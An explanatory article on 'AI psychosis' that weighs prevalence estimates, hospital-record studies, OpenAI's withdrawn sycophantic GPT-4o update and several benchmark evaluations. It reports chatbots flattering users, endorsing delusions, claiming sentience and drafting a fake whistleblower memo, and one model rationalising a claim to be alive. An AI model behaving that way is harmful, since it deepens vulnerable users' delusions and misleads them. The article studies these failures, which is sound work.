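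The case for recognising a distinct condition is mostly practical. *An Echo Chamber of One* argues that a name would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs, and would let researchers and regulators count cases by the same criteria. The reported cases also look unusual because delusions predominate. But the article notes that existing diagnoses may cover these cases, that the popular name implies a cause nobody has proved, and that people may start to interpret their own experiences through a label they found online.

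The two sides are closer than they appear from their titles. Joshua Au Yeung, the article's lead author, had earlier proposed a very broad definition of AI psychosis, which Nielsen and Osler criticise at length. In the article, he now prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it makes no claim about cause. Nielsen and Osler still think chatbots can be harmful. They worry about what they call existential drift, in which a person still feels they share a world with others, but the only "other" is a machine that adapts to them. They also see some use in the alarming name "AI psychosis" as a way to put pressure on AI companies.

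There is much more argument than data on this question. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the scoping review, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

### What would settle it

For now, the best-supported claim is that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability. It fits the chat logs and the experiment on confidence, and it explains why most users come to no harm. It is also the hardest of the three claims to refute, because someone can always find a vulnerability afterward, and families who look back for warning signs usually find some.

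To tell whether chatbots cause delusions or draw people already unwell, researchers would have to assess people before they became heavy users and follow them for years. If chatbots only supply the subject of delusions people would have had anyway, the number of new psychosis cases should stay flat while a growing share of them feature AI. If chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability, people with a personal or family history of psychosis should have more or longer episodes when they use chatbots heavily than when they don't. A rise in first episodes among heavy users whom doctors had earlier judged low-risk would be the best evidence that chatbots can make healthy people ill.

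Researchers could also run an experiment, if it aims to reduce harm. They could recruit heavy chatbot users and randomly give half of them a version that disagrees more readily and abandons its own earlier errors. If delusions became rarer or milder in that group, the chatbot's behaviour would have to be part of the cause. Serious cases are rare, so the trial would need a great many people or would have to settle for measuring conviction and preoccupation instead.

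A patient's recovery after giving up ChatGPT is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the delusions. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported cases are acute and transient psychotic disorder, which comes on suddenly and often clears up within weeks. If they are right, some of these patients would have recovered even if they had kept using the chatbot.

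## How many people are affected and whether companies have fixed it

Readers in a Lemmy thread started by Corgana quoted two more claims from 404 Media's article. r/accelerate's moderator guessed, "based on the numbers we're seeing on reddit", that LLMs were convincing "at least tens of thousands of users" of such delusions at that moment. The moderator also expected the problem to stop once AI companies noticed it, tried to provoke it in tests (red-teaming) and patched their models, but this forecast has held up less well than the guess.

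### Why the bans give no rate

The bans can't give us a rate, because they don't show how many people are affected or how many people they were drawn from. Nobody knows how many heavy chatbot users read r/accelerate. People who think they have woken an AI are probably more common there than among chatbot users in general, but most of them presumably never post on Reddit. Estimating 10,000 affected people from 100 bans assumes that r/accelerate had seen one in a hundred of them, but it might have seen one in ten or one in ten thousand. LessWrong's daily count of new users has the same limitation.

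Still, the guess of 20,000 people was modest. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million active users in April 2025, so 20,000 would have been one user in 25,000.

### Counting cases and counting friends

The Human Line Project has far more information about its cases than the moderators had about theirs. According to The Logic, a Canadian news site, its staff and volunteers look through Reddit and other forums for stories of harm, then send questionnaires to the people affected or to worried friends and relatives. The questionnaires cover whether the affected person has lost a job, has been in hospital, or believes the AI is alive. The project had documented more than 240 cases when The Logic reported on it, and by March 2026 it had stories from 22 countries, according to a Guardian article that Stephen (2026)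 quotes. That count of cases is only a minimum, and the project could have found that many whether the true number was a thousand or a million.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, got closer to a rate by asking people about their friends. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he describes a survey that 4,156 of his readers answered without knowing the subject in advance. He asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. They reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers, which makes 150 people per reader:

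77 cases ÷ (4,156 × 150 people) = 77 ÷ 623,400, or about 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To check the method, he also asked how many people close to the readers had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers nearly matched the known rates. This is good evidence that readers can count their acquaintances, but a friend's delusional conversations with ChatGPT are easier to miss than his name.

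Sixty of the readers' descriptions were clear enough to sort and sounded at least roughly like AI psychosis. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 involved a different risk factor, such as drug use, and in 16 the person had picked up odd ideas but otherwise stayed mostly normal. Only 6 described someone with no known risk factor who became fully psychotic. Counting only those 6 gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 people a year.

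In the United States, with roughly 340 million people, the loose rate would mean about 34,000 cases a year and the strict rate about 3,400. The loose rate is fairer to compare with the moderator's guess, because the moderator meant people with grand beliefs, whatever their medical history.

### OpenAI's weekly figure

OpenAI, which can search its users' conversations, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people. If the share stayed the same, it would be 630,000 of the 900 million weekly users reported in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental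 Health*.

The number of people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged could be much smaller than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI looked for signs of illness regardless of their cause, so its figure may include someone with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions hearing voices in an unrelated conversation. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have more than 200,000 new cases a year even without chatbots.

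OpenAI also warns that a search for something this rare will produce false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, shows such signs, and the system catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it will flag 72,000 real cases and about 480,000 false ones. That total is about 0.07% of users, which matches the published figure. These error rates are invented because OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones.

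The search could also miss some types of users the moderators were banning. For example, a calm, articulate user who is certain they have solved physics may show no sign of psychosis or mania.

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found "rare but concerning cases" of distorted reality, according to a Sky News item that Stephen quotes. The finding is about conversations, so it can't be converted directly into a number of people.

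### What hospital records add

Researchers in Denmark searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients, or 0.07%. This percentage matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. The 38 include patients with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that delusions worsened in 11.

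The records stop in June 2025, about when r/accelerate's moderators made their announcement. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the team could find only what staff had written down. He also thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care. They found 28 people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which suggests that people can have such delusions without talking to a chatbot.

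The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the total, or about 1 in 7,700. The Danish rate for worsened delusions alone is about 1 in 4,900, so these rates are closer to each other than the two hospital studies' headline figures are. Seventeen of the 28 were having a first psychotic episode, but the researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases.

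Bergson and colleagues mistakenly write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's figures are shares of one week's users and of messages, so the similar percentages don't confirm each other.

None of these studies measures exactly what the moderator had in mind. Alexander's rough estimate comes closest, at tens of thousands of people in the United States alone, so the moderator's guess of "at least tens of thousands" was reasonable and may have been low.

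### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already admitted to part of the problem when the moderator described companies as "not aware of the issue enough". On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

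The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt something was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead with the update because users in trials liked the new version.

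Withdrawing the update could not have ended the problem. The update was available for only a few days, and users then went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to challenge delusions.

One reader in Corgana's thread asked why companies would cut off "their main proponents". Corgana thought that only bad press would make them act. Later events gave some support to both views. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that it was colder, and OpenAI soon brought the old model back. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after families had sued the company and newspapers had covered several deaths.

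### What OpenAI changed later

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, by then a version of GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wanted the model to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that might be related to mental distress. It also widened access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert their thoughts, then suggests breathing exercises and talking to someone.

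In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the new model behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies to such conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. That is a much smaller improvement, although the comparison is with a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation.

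OpenAI tested its own product against its own definition of a good reply, so outside tests matter a great deal.

### Tests with invented users

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that September with conversations written by a clinician. In each 12-message conversation, an imaginary user starts out lonely or curious, forms a strange idea, becomes certain of it and then wants help acting on it. Each of the eight stories has two versions, one where the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly and one where the user hides them behind innocent-sounding requests.

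Another LLM scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with or adding to it. The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, followed by GPT-5 with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested that the user get help. The models did worse when the user disguised the delusion, and they agreed most with grandiose and messianic beliefs, the kind r/accelerate was dealing with.

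The differences between the models give some support to the moderator's forecast, because they suggest that companies could already build a chatbot that resisted delusions much better than GPT-4o did. But the user in these conversations follows a script, and so ignores even excellent advice from the chatbot.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had an LLM called Kimi K2 play a more responsive user. They wrote only general instructions for it and took 14 opening messages from an earlier test, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. They tried each opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on ChatGPT's website and through the API, the interface programmers use, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

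On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials and then a fake official denial. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back.

GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. This is a problem for most research on the subject, including Au Yeung and colleagues' study, because researchers usually test models through an API, which the public mostly doesn't use.

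Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an earlier test created by team member Sam Paech that had supplied their opening messages. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. This fits OpenAI's claim of a large improvement over the August version. It also means a test result can go out of date in weeks without anyone outside the company knowing.

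However, an LLM can be an unrealistic stand-in for a patient. One simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while chatting throughout, and GPT-5 responded as if this were real. The researchers had not checked their simulated user against real conversations, and 20 turns is short compared with the sessions in which real people have got into trouble.

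### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reused chat logs from the study of delusional spirals instead of inventing a user. The researchers chose 589 excerpts from 18 people's conversations, most about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. They gave each excerpt to a newer model, one user message at a time, and had GPT-5.1 judge the model's replies. The next user message always followed the original chatbot's answer, not the newer model's.

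The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour. Higher figures are worse in the first three columns and better in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Ascribes grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 70.0 |
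| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's models have improved greatly. The researchers picked passages in which the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, and GPT-5.4 hardly ever did so in the same passages. The other companies' models did worse, and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's new caution can switch to another company's model.

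Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusional behaviour. Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference, and one Qwen model's reasoning included an excuse for claiming to be alive. According to that reasoning, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but within the story it was alive through the user's love.

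The models showed more of the old behaviour in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers added the preceding 350 messages. Most people who enter a delusional spiral have exchanged far more than 20 messages, so the figures in the table probably make the models look safer than they are.

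GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions much less often when the researchers ran it again. They expected some of this drop because they had selected its worst moments. But the new run also lacked ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and its hidden instructions, so the test may understate how often the model endorses delusions in real use. The test may also overstate the problem for some models, because a model that has to continue from another chatbot's delusional messages may endorse ideas it would never have endorsed by itself.

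The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, and companies have released others since. GPT-5 changed quickly in 2025, so the scores may not apply to the chatbots people were using at the end of 2026.

The users in these transcripts are real, but they can't react to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 tells someone "no", that person might calm down, keep arguing for hours or switch to Grok. All three tests measure what chatbots write, not how those replies affect the people reading them. Moore and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof that a model is clinically safe.

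Awakening posts became rarer on LessWrong as the models changed, as the moderator's forecast would predict, but neither those posts nor r/accelerate's bans are a good measure of how many people are ill or have recovered. OpenAI could repeat its weekly estimate to see whether the 0.07% has fallen, though it has cautioned that later figures may not be directly comparable because its methods will change.
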